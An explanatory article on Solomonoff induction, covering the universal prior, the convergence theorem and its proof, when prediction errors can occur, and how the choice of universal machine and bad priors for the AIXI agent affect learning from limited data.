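# Limits of Solomonoff induction as a guide to practical learning from limited data

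## How Solomonoff induction makes predictions

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of how to predict the next item in a sequence from the items seen so far. Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data, gives short programs more weight than long ones, drops the programs that the data contradict, and predicts using the rest. No computer can carry out the whole procedure, so researchers use it as an ideal to compare practical methods against.

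When a computer could simulate the source of the data, Solomonoff induction's total prediction error over an endless stream is finite, and for a simple source it is small. An ideal reasoner can therefore learn from very little data, but people disagree about what this implies for real ones. In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied, in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?*, that talk of Solomonoff induction's upper limits misleads people about how little new information correlated data carry.

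### Bits, programs and complexity

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. The theory deals with strings of bits, and any digital record is such a string. *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of a robot with a webcam. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, 32 bits of colour per pixel and 60 frames a second, the robot receives about four billion bits a second. A question such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow then becomes a question about which bits will come next.

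A program is also a string of bits, one that makes a machine print some output. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it as input. An ordinary computer is a universal machine except that its memory is finite. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own code for programs, so the length of a program depends on the choice of machine.

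The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine U print x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate this with two numbers, each a thousand digits long. The phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" completely describes the first in about 25 characters. The second is random and has no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so its shortest description is roughly the number itself. The complexity of a hypothesis is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes its predictions.

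Unlike everyday simplicity, this kind depends only on the length of the program, not on how long it runs, how much memory it uses or how hard a student would find it. A part can also be more complex than the whole. As Arbital points out, a short program can print every possible book one after another, but a program that prints one particular book has to contain enough information to distinguish that book from all the others.

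### Bayes' rule and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to change the odds between two hypotheses when an observation comes in. One multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable one hypothesis makes the observation than the other does:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of fair. A head has probability 1/2 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed, so each head doubles the odds that it is two-headed. Ten heads in a row multiply those odds by 1,024, making the two hypotheses about equally likely. A single tail would rule out the two-headed coin, which can't land tails.

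The likelihood ratio therefore measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. When it equals 1, the observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, and the odds do not change. Bayes' rule does not specify what the odds should be before any data arrive, and Solomonoff set out to provide a way to assign them.

### The method in four steps

1. List every program that the chosen universal machine can run.
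2. Give each program a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. A 5-bit program gets 1/32, a 6-bit program 1/64, and so on.
3. Compare each program with the data, and discard it if its output departs from them. If a hypothesis gives probabilities in place of definite bits, multiply its weight by the probability that it gave to each bit that came.
4. Add up the remaining weight behind "the next bit is 1" and the remaining weight behind "the next bit is 0". Each sum, as a share of the total, is the predicted probability.

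The third step applies Bayes' rule to all hypotheses at once. Rathmanner and Hutter derive the weights in the second step, which penalize length, from a principle of indifference. For example, the universal machine might receive a random 12-bit string, with all 4,096 such strings equally probable. A 5-bit program takes up the first five bits and leaves the other seven free, so 128 strings begin with it. Only one string matches any given 12-bit program. Short programs get more weight because they are more likely to occur by chance.

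Solomonoff induction usually keeps the total weight of all programs from exceeding 1 by allowing only codes in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Without this restriction, 0, 1 and 01 could all be valid programs, and their weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would already add up to more than 1.

These pieces combine into one formula. The universal prior M gives every finite string x the probability

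M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p that make U print an output beginning with x, and that would no longer print all of x if they lost their last bit. In words, M(x) is the chance that a universal machine prints x first when its input is a series of fair coin tosses. The shortest program in the sum has the largest weight, and M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). To predict, one divides: the probability that x continues with a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

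Some programs print x and then never print another bit, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). This makes M a semimeasure rather than a probability measure. Researchers disagree about what the missing probability means. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe two interpretations, one treating it as the chance that the sequence ends and the other as a defect of the predictor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity. Solomonoff preferred to rescale the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they sum to 1.

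The formula can represent chance even though every program in it prints one fixed output. One of the programs copies the rest of its input to its output. Printing n particular bits this way takes a few bits of instructions followed by all n bits of data, so each new bit observed halves the program's weight, just as Bayes' rule does to the fair-coin hypothesis. The same reasoning extends to other random processes. Rathmanner and Hutter report that M agrees, up to a constant factor, with a mixture of all computable probabilistic hypotheses in which each hypothesis ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)).

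### An example with three programs

Suppose only three programs matter on a universal machine. Program A is 5 bits long and prints ones forever. Program B is 7 bits long and prints alternating ones and zeros forever, starting with a one. Program C is 12 bits long and prints eight ones followed by zeros forever. Their starting weights are 1/32, 1/128 and 1/4,096, a ratio of 128 to 32 to 1.

| Data so far | A | B | C | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
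|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 128 | 32 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 128 | 32 | 1 | 80.1% |
| 11 | 128 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| eight ones | 128 | 0 | 1 | 99.2% |
| nine ones | 128 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first bit changes nothing, since all three programs print a 1. The second bit eliminates B. The odds of A to C stay at 128 to 1 through the eighth bit, because both programs give each of those ones probability 1. The preference for A comes entirely from A being seven bits shorter than C (2 to the power 7 is 128). A 1 as the ninth bit would eliminate C, while a 0 would eliminate A and give C all the weight.

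The eight ones are strong evidence for A over the fair coin, favouring A by a factor of 2 at every step, or 256 to 1 in total. They provide no evidence for choosing between hypotheses that assign them the same probability. How much we can learn from data therefore depends on which hypotheses remain under consideration and whether they disagree about the data, and the number of bits determines neither.

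The example has only three programs, so some of its probabilities reach 100%. The full theory includes a program like C for every possible switching point, and each further 1 in a run rules out only the programs that would have switched at that point. A program that prints n ones and then a zero has to specify n, which takes about K(n) bits. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore give the probability of a 0 after n ones as 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor.

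Oddly, M gives a break in the pattern a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because round numbers have short descriptions, although both probabilities are tiny. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that some caution at simple numbers is reasonable because structure is common in the world. They add that a reasoner who had lost count of the observations would average over many possible counts, which would smooth out these differences in probability.

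### Origins, and the case for a gold standard

The central idea of Solomonoff induction came up in conversation at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, recount that John McCarthy wanted to put every mathematical problem in the form "find an input that makes this machine print the desired output". Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence continues does not fit that form. McCarthy suggested that if a machine printed the beginning of the sequence and then carried on, its continuation would be a reasonable guess, but the discussion went no further at the time.

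Solomonoff had studied under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's. In a 1960 technical report, he proposed giving a sequence the probability 2^(−n) if its shortest description has n binary digits. He gave the full account in two journal papers. The first, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), offered several models of prediction but, according to its abstract, few rigorous results. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently reached the same notion of complexity in 1963–64, while working on randomness and information. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the rigorous framework in 1970 and 1971, and the formula for M above follows Levin's version.

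Solomonoff later wrote that algorithmic probability, another name for M, could serve as "a kind of 'Gold standard'" for induction even though nobody can compute it. Its appeal is partly philosophical, because the theory keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, as Epicurus advised, while favouring the simpler ones, as William of Ockham did. It also has a practical appeal for statisticians, who normally have to choose a prior and defend it. According to Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, the single distribution M can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) still calls Solomonoff induction the gold standard for a predictor with no knowledge of the subject, because in the long run it does as well as any computable rival on any sequence. The paper also calls it unsuitable for practical use.

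Admirers often compare Solomonoff induction with perfect chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game. No machine can do that, but the description made clear what chess programs were trying to approximate. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and Arbital concedes that this took new ideas about pruning the search and judging positions as well as faster hardware. The comparison is also loose because the rules of chess determine what perfect play is, whereas each universal machine defines its own M, and the theory, as Sterkenburg stresses, justifies every such M equally.

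## What the convergence theorem guarantees

In 1978, Solomonoff proved the method's central theorem, which limits how much two predictors' probabilities can differ in total over an infinite stream of bits. One predictor uses the true distribution μ, the computable process that generates the data, so it gives every next bit exactly the right probability. The other uses the universal prior M and has no information about μ at the start.

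### The theorem and its proof

Before each bit arrives, take the difference between the probability of a 1 under M and the probability of a 1 under μ, and square it. Add up these squares over the whole stream, then average the sum over all the streams that μ could produce. The total error bound is:

expected sum of squared errors ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 × K(μ)

Here K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The formula leaves out an additive constant that depends on the universal machine. If the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits long, the sum is at most about 347, even if the stream goes on forever.

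Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a compact proof, which goes as follows.

1. M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. In the mixture of hypotheses that M amounts to, μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), and the other terms can't be negative. So M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every string x, however long.
2. This fraction limits the extra log loss. A predictor's log loss on a bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that came: 1 bit of loss for a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits for a probability of 1/1,024. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole string. By step 1, M's total loss exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits.
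3. The chain rule of probability spreads this excess over time, as a sum with one term for each bit. A single term can be negative, when M happens to give the actual bit a higher probability than μ does. Its average under μ, which statisticians call the relative entropy, is never negative, because no predictor beats the true probabilities on average. So the stream produces an endless series of non-negative averages that add up to at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) × ln 2 in the units of natural logarithms.
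4. An inequality turns relative entropy into squared error. If the true probability of a 1 is y and the predictor gives it z, then 2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)), and the right-hand side is the relative entropy for that bit. With y = 0.5 and z = 0.75, for example, the left side is 0.125 and the right side about 0.144. Adding up both sides over the stream and dividing by 2 gives the theorem.

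Step 4 needs probabilities that sum to 1, so Hutter uses the rescaled version of M. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, and step 1 still holds. Peter Gács proved a version of the theorem for M without rescaling. Solomonoff (2003) states in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that the constant in Gács's version is much larger, so the errors of the rescaled predictor can shrink much faster.

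The size of the bound makes intuitive sense. A message that completely describes μ would take K(μ) bits, and starting without that description adds no more than the message's length to M's log loss.

### Streams without chance

When a stream is deterministic, like the binary digits of π, μ gives probability 1 to a single sequence. The error at each step is then the probability that M gave to the wrong bit, and these errors, without squaring, add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit program. This limit is twice the earlier one, but it applies to a stricter measure, because an error of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total instead of 0.01.

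Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves the deterministic version in a few lines. If M assigns probability p to the correct next bit, its error 1 − p is at most the log loss, −ln p. The log losses over a string x add up to −ln M(x), and M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)).

In the three-program example from the previous section, suppose the true program is C, which prints eight ones and then zeros and starts with 1/161 of the total weight. The predictor gives the wrong bit a probability of 0 at the first step, 0.199 at the second, 0 from the third to the eighth, 0.992 at the ninth, and 0 from then on. These errors add up to 1.19, well below the bound of ln 161, about 5.08. Most of the error comes at the ninth bit, right after six perfect predictions.

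A predictor that always guesses the bit it considers more probable makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that whenever such a guess is wrong, the actual bit had a probability of 1/2 or less, so the probability of the whole string at least halves. That probability starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−K(μ)), so it can halve at most K(μ) times. If a 1,000-bit program generates a billion bits, the predictor therefore guesses at least 999,999,000 of them correctly.

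### Why the result is impressive

The theorem assumes very little about the data. Most results in statistics require independent observations or a process whose behaviour stays the same over time. Hutter stresses that Solomonoff's theorem requires neither, only that some program computes μ.

The bound also doesn't grow with the length of the stream. A standard Bayesian model with d adjustable numerical parameters accumulates extra log loss as it estimates them, totaling about (d/2) × ln n after n observations, which grows slowly but without limit. M's extra loss stays below K(μ) × ln 2 whenever μ is computable.

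A low average error over streams could still hide very large errors on a few of them, but *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) shows that such streams are very rare. The paper measures the gap between M and μ at each step by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The expected sum of these distances is at most K(μ) × ln 2, and the chance that the sum exceeds this bound by more than c is at most e^(−c/2). For a 1,000-bit source, the chance of a sum above 713 is less than 1 in 20,000.

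Small squared errors do not guarantee few wrong guesses. If the gap at step n were 1/n, the squared gaps would have a finite sum but the gaps would not. Hutter's *New Error Bounds* limits the number of extra wrong guesses for predictors that guess 1 with the same probability they assign to it. If a predictor that knows μ makes E errors on average, one that uses M makes fewer than H + √(2EH) more, where H is at most about K(μ) × ln 2. Suppose the source takes 1,000 bits to describe and is so noisy that even the predictor that knows μ makes a million errors. The one using M then makes fewer than 38,000 more, or under 4%.

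No other method could do much better across all sources. Averaged over all streams that consist of a 1,000-bit string followed by zeros, any method guesses half of the first 1,000 bits wrong, which makes 500 errors. The shortest program for nearly all of these streams is about 1,000 bits long. Hutter uses this kind of counting argument to conclude that, for most sources, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

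### What the total leaves open

A limit on total error does not determine when the errors occur. As Hutter notes, it therefore gives someone who has made a fixed number of observations no guarantee about the next one. For a short stream, it may give no guarantee at all. If the limit is 1,000 wrong guesses, a predictor could get every one of the first 1,000 bits wrong and stay within it. When the source involves chance, poor predictions can continue for longer. A limit of 347 on the total squared error allows up to about 35,000 predictions that miss the true probability by 0.1 or more, and nothing in the theorem prevents these from all coming first.

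The errors can also come very late. For example, a program of roughly 1,000 bits can print a zero at every position except 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it prints the next bit from a stored list of 900 random bits. M soon gives high probability to the zeros, but it can do little better than even odds on each stored bit, since the earlier bits give no clue to it. After a billion bits, the program has printed 29 of the stored bits and has 871 left, the last of them at position 2^900. The total error is about 450, within the limit of 693, and almost all of it comes later in the stream than anyone will ever observe.

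Rathmanner and Hutter state that, for deterministic streams, the error at step n is below 1/n for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. Solomonoff inferred from the finite total that the errors in the individual bits must decrease faster than 1/n. If he meant every bit, the stored list is a counterexample.

The theorem also assumes that μ is computable. Without this assumption, every predictor fails on some sequence. Leike describes how to construct such a sequence for any given predictor, by making each bit 0 if the predictor gives 0 a probability below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The sequence is deterministic, yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. If the predictor is an ordinary program, another program can generate this sequence. The theorem can hold for M only because no program can compute M, so the sequence on which M fails is not computable either and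 falls outside the theorem.

This assumption is less restrictive in practice than it looks. Hutter observes that finding an incomputable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the widely held view that a Turing machine can carry out any effective procedure. M also predicts well on some incomputable sources, because on any source its extra log loss compared with a computable predictor ξ is at most about K(ξ) bits. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability that no program can compute. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), still converges to the right value. M must do almost as well as Laplace's rule, so its total loss, though no longer finite, grows only like ½ × ln n. The greater difficulty with real data is that K(μ) may be very large and, as Solomonoff acknowledged, we normally don't know it.

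Good predictions do not require the right theory. Leike gives the example of a process that produces a 1 with probability 1/3 and a predictor that puts the probability at 1/4. Someone who bets on the more probable bit will bet on 0 every time with either probability, so the error causes no extra wrong guesses. Solomonoff's theorem sets a stricter standard because it limits the total squared error, and a constant gap of 1/12 would eventually exceed that limit. But the theorem does not distinguish between two programs that print the same stream. It also covers only the stream that actually arrives. If two hypotheses disagree about what a camera would have recorded had someone turned it around, the disagreement adds nothing to the total.

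A predictor can satisfy the convergence theorem and still be far off about the probability of rare events. Hutter and Muchnik describe a source that prints a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³) and otherwise prints a 0. With 45% probability it never prints a 1, and on that all-zero stream M assigns a 1 at step n a probability of at least about 1/n², up to a constant factor. Both probabilities go to zero, so their difference does too, as the theorem requires. But M's estimate is too high by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. At step 1,000, the true probability is one in two billion, while M's estimate is around one in a million or higher, ignoring the constant factor.

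### After a long run of ones

M can take a long time to become certain even on the simplest possible stream, one made up entirely of ones. After n ones, M gives a zero a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), as noted earlier. For most n this is no more than about 1/n, and 1/n is close to the probability that Laplace's rule gives. Laplace believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, so he put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

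The exceptions are the values of n with short descriptions. A typical number near a million takes about 29 bits to specify, 20 for its binary digits and the rest to mark where they end. The number 2^20 is also close to a million, but it can be specified by giving 20, in about 9 bits, and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. Leaving constants aside, M gives a zero after 2^20 ones a probability of about one in 500, compared with one in 500 million after a typical number of ones of similar size. The number 2^(2^20) has more than 300,000 digits, but its description is only one instruction longer, so the probability of a zero after that many ones is still not much lower.

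There is no computable limit on how long this goes on. The last position at which a zero has a probability of at least 2^(−k) is roughly the largest number that a k-bit program can print. That number is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. So no program can take a confidence level and compute how many ones are enough to keep M at or above that level for good.

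These spikes are limited because the quantities 2^(−K(n)) add up to at most 1 over all n, so no more than about a thousand positions in the entire infinite stream can have a value above one in a thousand. The spikes also rarely affect guesses. After the first few ones, a predictor that uses M to bet on the more probable bit will bet on 1 every time and always be right. However, the probability M assigns to the pattern never breaking approaches 1 slowly.

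### When a long-standing rule changes

A pessimistic argument about learning starts from the same facts. A learner that prefers simple hypotheses will give more weight to "this rule always holds" than to "this rule holds until step n, and then another one does". Before step n, the data fit both equally well. If the rule changes at step n, the learner will make a bad prediction no matter how much data it has seen. Such failures become rarer over time, which looks like growing reliability. If this is right, people who develop an AI system by trial and error may see it work for a long time and still be unprepared for its next failure. The conclusion is that a learner should never lose access to a source of correct answers.

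Solomonoff considered a similar case, in which a predictor is asked questions about algebra until its errors are small and is then suddenly asked about linguistics. We would not expect its errors to stay small. Solomonoff explained that the complexity of the source suddenly increases, since a source that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer description. In the theorem, though, K(μ) has one value for the whole stream, so it would be more exact to say that the source had the longer description all along and that the algebra answers did not reveal it.

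The finite total counts against part of the pessimistic argument. Every surprise uses up some of the K(μ) bits of log loss available. If M gives the actual bit a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 20 bits, so a deterministic source with a 1,000-bit program can produce at most 50 surprises of that size. M can also learn to predict changes of rule. If the rule changes at every power of two, a short program describes all the changes, and M will learn the schedule after a few of them. Because of the spikes, a change after 2^20 steps adds about 9 bits to M's loss, while a change at a typical step nearby adds about 29.

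The rest of the argument holds. The predictor makes only finitely many bad predictions, but the theorem doesn't limit how late they can occur. An observer can't work out how many remain without knowing K(μ), which can't be inferred from a long run of accurate predictions. The conclusion about correct answers is also well supported, because the theorem applies only to a predictor that sees each actual bit before it predicts the next one.

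### Random sequences on which convergence fails

The theorem implies that M's predictions approach those of μ with probability 1. They may fail to do so on some sequences, but μ assigns those sequences a total probability of zero. For some time, researchers hoped to show that none of these sequences looks like typical output of μ.

The usual way to make this precise is Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out, such as having the right long-run frequency of ones. Equivalently, the probability M gives to any initial segment of the sequence is at most some fixed multiple of the probability μ gives it. A source produces such a sequence with probability 1. Hutter and Muchnik report that a standard textbook's proof that M converges on all such sequences was wrong.

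They then constructed a counterexample for a fair coin, starting with a sequence built bit by bit. The next bit is 0 if adding a 0 gives a string to which M assigns no more probability than the coin does, and 1 otherwise. M's probability for the string therefore never rises above the coin's, which makes the sequence random. In one version of the proof, they then mix M with a second hypothesis designed around this sequence. The mixture is still universal because it contains M. But at infinitely many steps where the next bit is 0, it gives that 0 a probability well above the coin's 1/2. The mixture therefore fails to converge to the coin's probabilities, even though it favors the correct bit at those steps.

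This result left open whether some better-chosen universal predictor could avoid the problem. According to Saarinen's *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2015 that every universal mixture fails on some sequence that is random for a fair coin, if convergence is required for the probabilities of both possible next bits. Saarinen extends both results beyond the fair coin to any computable source that always keeps each bit's probability between a fixed minimum and a matching maximum. It is still unknown whether they hold for all computable sources. It is also unknown whether, for these more general sources, every universal predictor must fail on the narrower test, which requires convergence only for the probability of the bit that actually occurs.

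The stronger proof's result is less alarming because of how the proof works. Saarinen, following Lattimore and Hutter, shows that M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed margin at infinitely many steps. The failure comes from this missing probability, so the proof doesn't directly carry over to the rescaled version of M that Solomonoff preferred. Hutter and Muchnik also constructed a predictor that converges on every random sequence, but it is not universal.

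Saarinen calls the sequences on which M fails adversarial, because they look designed to make it fail. Since they are also typical outputs of the source by the usual definition, Saarinen asks whether they could appear in real training data, and suggests that Solomonoff's predictor may still be ideal in practice for tasks where nobody is trying to make it fail. By the theorem, all the failures together have probability zero, so the danger of meeting one by accident is negligible. Building one on purpose by Hutter and Muchnik's method would require comparing M with μ at every step, which no program can do.

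## How the choice of universal machine shapes early predictions

The total error bound is proportional to K(μ), which depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine alters K(μ) by a limited amount, so the choice hardly matters over an endless stream of observations, but it can determine which theory a reasoner believes during the first few hundred or few thousand.

### The invariance theorem

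Suppose one person measures program length in the programming language Lisp and another in Python. A Lisp machine can run any Python program if a Lisp program that interprets Python comes first. So the shortest Lisp description of a string x is never longer than the shortest Python description plus the interpreter:

K_Lisp(x) ≤ K_Python(x) + length of the interpreter

The same holds in the other direction, so for any x the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer translator. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s.

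In *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) number all machines and build a universal one, U. To run program p on machine number e, U receives e zeros, then a 1, then p. This proves that U can print anything machine e can, from an input e + 1 bits longer than the one machine e needs. The extra length depends on the machine but not on the output.

Some machines can simulate all others but still fall outside the invariance theorem. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes one that reads its programs in unary, so that program number q is written as q ones. A 20-bit program could then become a string of about a million ones, and the added length has no fixed limit. Solomonoff induction needs a machine that adds at most a fixed number of bits when simulating any given machine's programs.

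If a translator between two universal machines is c bits long, one machine's prior gives every string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that the other's gives it. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* interprets this factor as the chance of guessing the translator at random.

In 1965, Kolmogorov expected the complexities measured on reasonable universal machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of *War and Peace*, which has millions of characters, would then be practically the same on any of these machines. For short sequences, however, *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that the constant bounding this difference becomes a fundamental problem, because it can be larger than the complexities being compared.

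### Two theories and two machines

Suppose theory A is 100 bits shorter than theory B on machine 1 and 100 bits longer on machine 2. The invariance theorem permits this if the translators between the machines are 100 bits long in each direction. Each translator would then be about as long as a dozen characters of text, well within Kolmogorov's range.

The user of machine 1 starts with odds of 2^100 to 1 (about 10^30 to 1) in favour of A, and the user of machine 2 starts with the same odds in favour of B. Suppose B is true and each observation gives 0.01 bit of evidence for it on average, a likelihood ratio of about 1.007. A coin toss gives this much evidence on average if the coin is fair under A and lands heads just under 56% of the time under B.

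| Observations | Evidence for B | Odds on machine 1 | Odds on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 2^100 to 1 for A | 2^100 to 1 for B |
| 5,000 | 50 bits | 2^50 to 1 for A | 2^150 to 1 for B |
| 10,000 | 100 bits | even | 2^200 to 1 for B |
| 11,000 | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 for B | 2^210 to 1 for B |

The two users agree on B only after more than 10,000 observations. Even then their odds differ by a factor of 2^200, as they did at the start, because each observation multiplies both users' odds by the same likelihood ratio. The factor of 2^200 stops affecting their predictions once both give B a probability close to 1. If each observation supplied 10 bits of evidence, they would need only 11 observations to reach the last row.

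This is consistent with the convergence theorem. For about 10,000 tosses, the user of machine 1 puts the chance of heads near 50% when the true chance is almost 56%. The squared errors add up to about 35, which is what the theorem permits for 100 bits of complexity. Each prediction is only slightly off, but if the theories also differ sharply on some question that the tosses do not test, this user will be confidently wrong about it throughout those tosses.

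### Machines that favour a chosen sequence

Changing the machine can also reverse the simplest predictions. In the earlier three-program example, a ninth one was 99.2% likely only because "ones forever" had a shorter program than "eight ones, then zeros". On a machine that swaps the two lengths, a zero is 99.2% likely after the same data.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a run of zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. The all-zeros program is longer on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has the second pattern as a basic operation. The name comes from "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and which is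 simpler depends on which words are taken as basic.

A far more biased machine is easy to build for any computable stream s. If the first input bit is 0, the machine prints s, and if it is 1, the machine runs the rest of the input on an ordinary universal machine U. This machine is also universal, and every program for U becomes only one bit longer, but its prior gives s a probability of at least 1/2 before any data arrive. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that any string, however complex, has complexity 1 on some machine. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance, since the designer would have to know the string beforehand.

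According to Sterkenburg, the effect of the choice of machine depends on whether one picks the machines or the sequence first. If one fixes two machines and then looks at longer and longer sequences, the complexities per symbol that they assign converge. If one fixes the sequence and then picks the two machines, the difference between the complexities they assign to it "can be literally anything", and so can the ratio between the probabilities.

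Even the convergence in the first case is weak, because it applies to the t-th roots of the probabilities that the two priors give to the first t symbols. If two priors give a million-bit string probabilities of 2^(−1,000) and 2^(−1,200), the first probability is 2^200 times the second, but their millionth roots are about 0.9993 and 0.9992. Sterkenburg adds that for any two universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, though a computable source has probability zero of producing one.

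The machine that favours s recovers quickly. Once the data depart from s, they rule out the program that outputs s. The remaining programs have the same relative weights as on U, so the predictions match U's from then on. Other constructions make predictions worse for longer.

### Bad universal priors

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter built on Solomonoff induction. AIXI weights all computable environments by a universal prior and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Each reward lies between 0 and 1.

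The indifference prior comes from a machine whose programs all start with m extra bits, one for each of the first m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one before the environment responds. All 2^m patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does in the first m steps. If only rewards from those steps count, every way of behaving is optimal.

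The same trick works for prediction if the extra bits flip the first m bits of a program's output. The prior then gives every m-bit string the same probability, so earlier bits don't help predict later ones among those m bits. If m is a billion, the predictor learns nothing from the first billion bits of data. This doesn't violate the error bound because, as Leike and Hutter note, the bound doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors when the shortest program is longer than m bits.

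A dogmatic prior can lock an agent into any computable policy, meaning a rule that fixes its action in every situation. The prior puts almost all its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. If about 1% of the weight remains on the ordinary mixture of environments, departing from the policy has an expected reward below 0.01, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

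Experience never corrects this belief. While the agent obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture give every observation the same probability, so their weights never change.

Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove that some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a standard formal measure of intelligence when the measure's weights come from a different machine. They also show that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some universal prior gives it nearly the maximum score. In a task that rewards correct guesses about the next bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that guesses one bit in three correctly, while random guessing would average one in two.

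These results rule out an invariance theorem for AIXI. They do not fully apply to Solomonoff induction, which receives the next bit regardless of its prediction and so cannot avoid evidence against a mistake. But they matter for any learner that chooses its own experiments. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), extra exploration eases the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were true.

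### Waiting for more data

The usual defence of Solomonoff induction is that such disagreements disappear as data accumulate. As Neth sets it out, the argument rests on a standard theorem of Bayesian statistics. If one person gives positive probability to everything that another considers possible, the second should assign probability 1 to their forecasts of all future events merging. Any two universal priors meet this condition, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

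That fraction also limits how much a poor choice of machine can hurt prediction. On any data, a predictor's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor on another machine by at most the length of the translator. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, the difference is trivial over a billion-bit stream.

The defence is much weaker for a learner with little data. A learner that assigns every bit a probability of 1/2 loses only 1,000 bits on the first 1,000 bits of data, so a limit of 1,000 extra bits rules out hardly any mistakes over that stretch. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) stresses that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and that the invariance theorem gives no rate of convergence. Neth also argues that computable approximations to Solomonoff induction do not always converge with one another.

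### Choosing a natural machine

A second defence is to exclude strange machines. Rathmanner and Hutter call a machine natural if it has no extreme bias. To test this, they suggest checking whether an agreed reference machine has a short translator for it. A machine with a long, complex string built in would fail, since the translator would have to contain the string. They concede that there is no agreed reference machine and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular. They add that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a code for programs, and that a natural code may be easier to argue for than a natural machine.

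Leike and Hutter object that the test only moves the choice to the reference machine. They report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid choosing a reference machine by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another. His method needed a set of weights that stays stable under this process, but no such weights exist.

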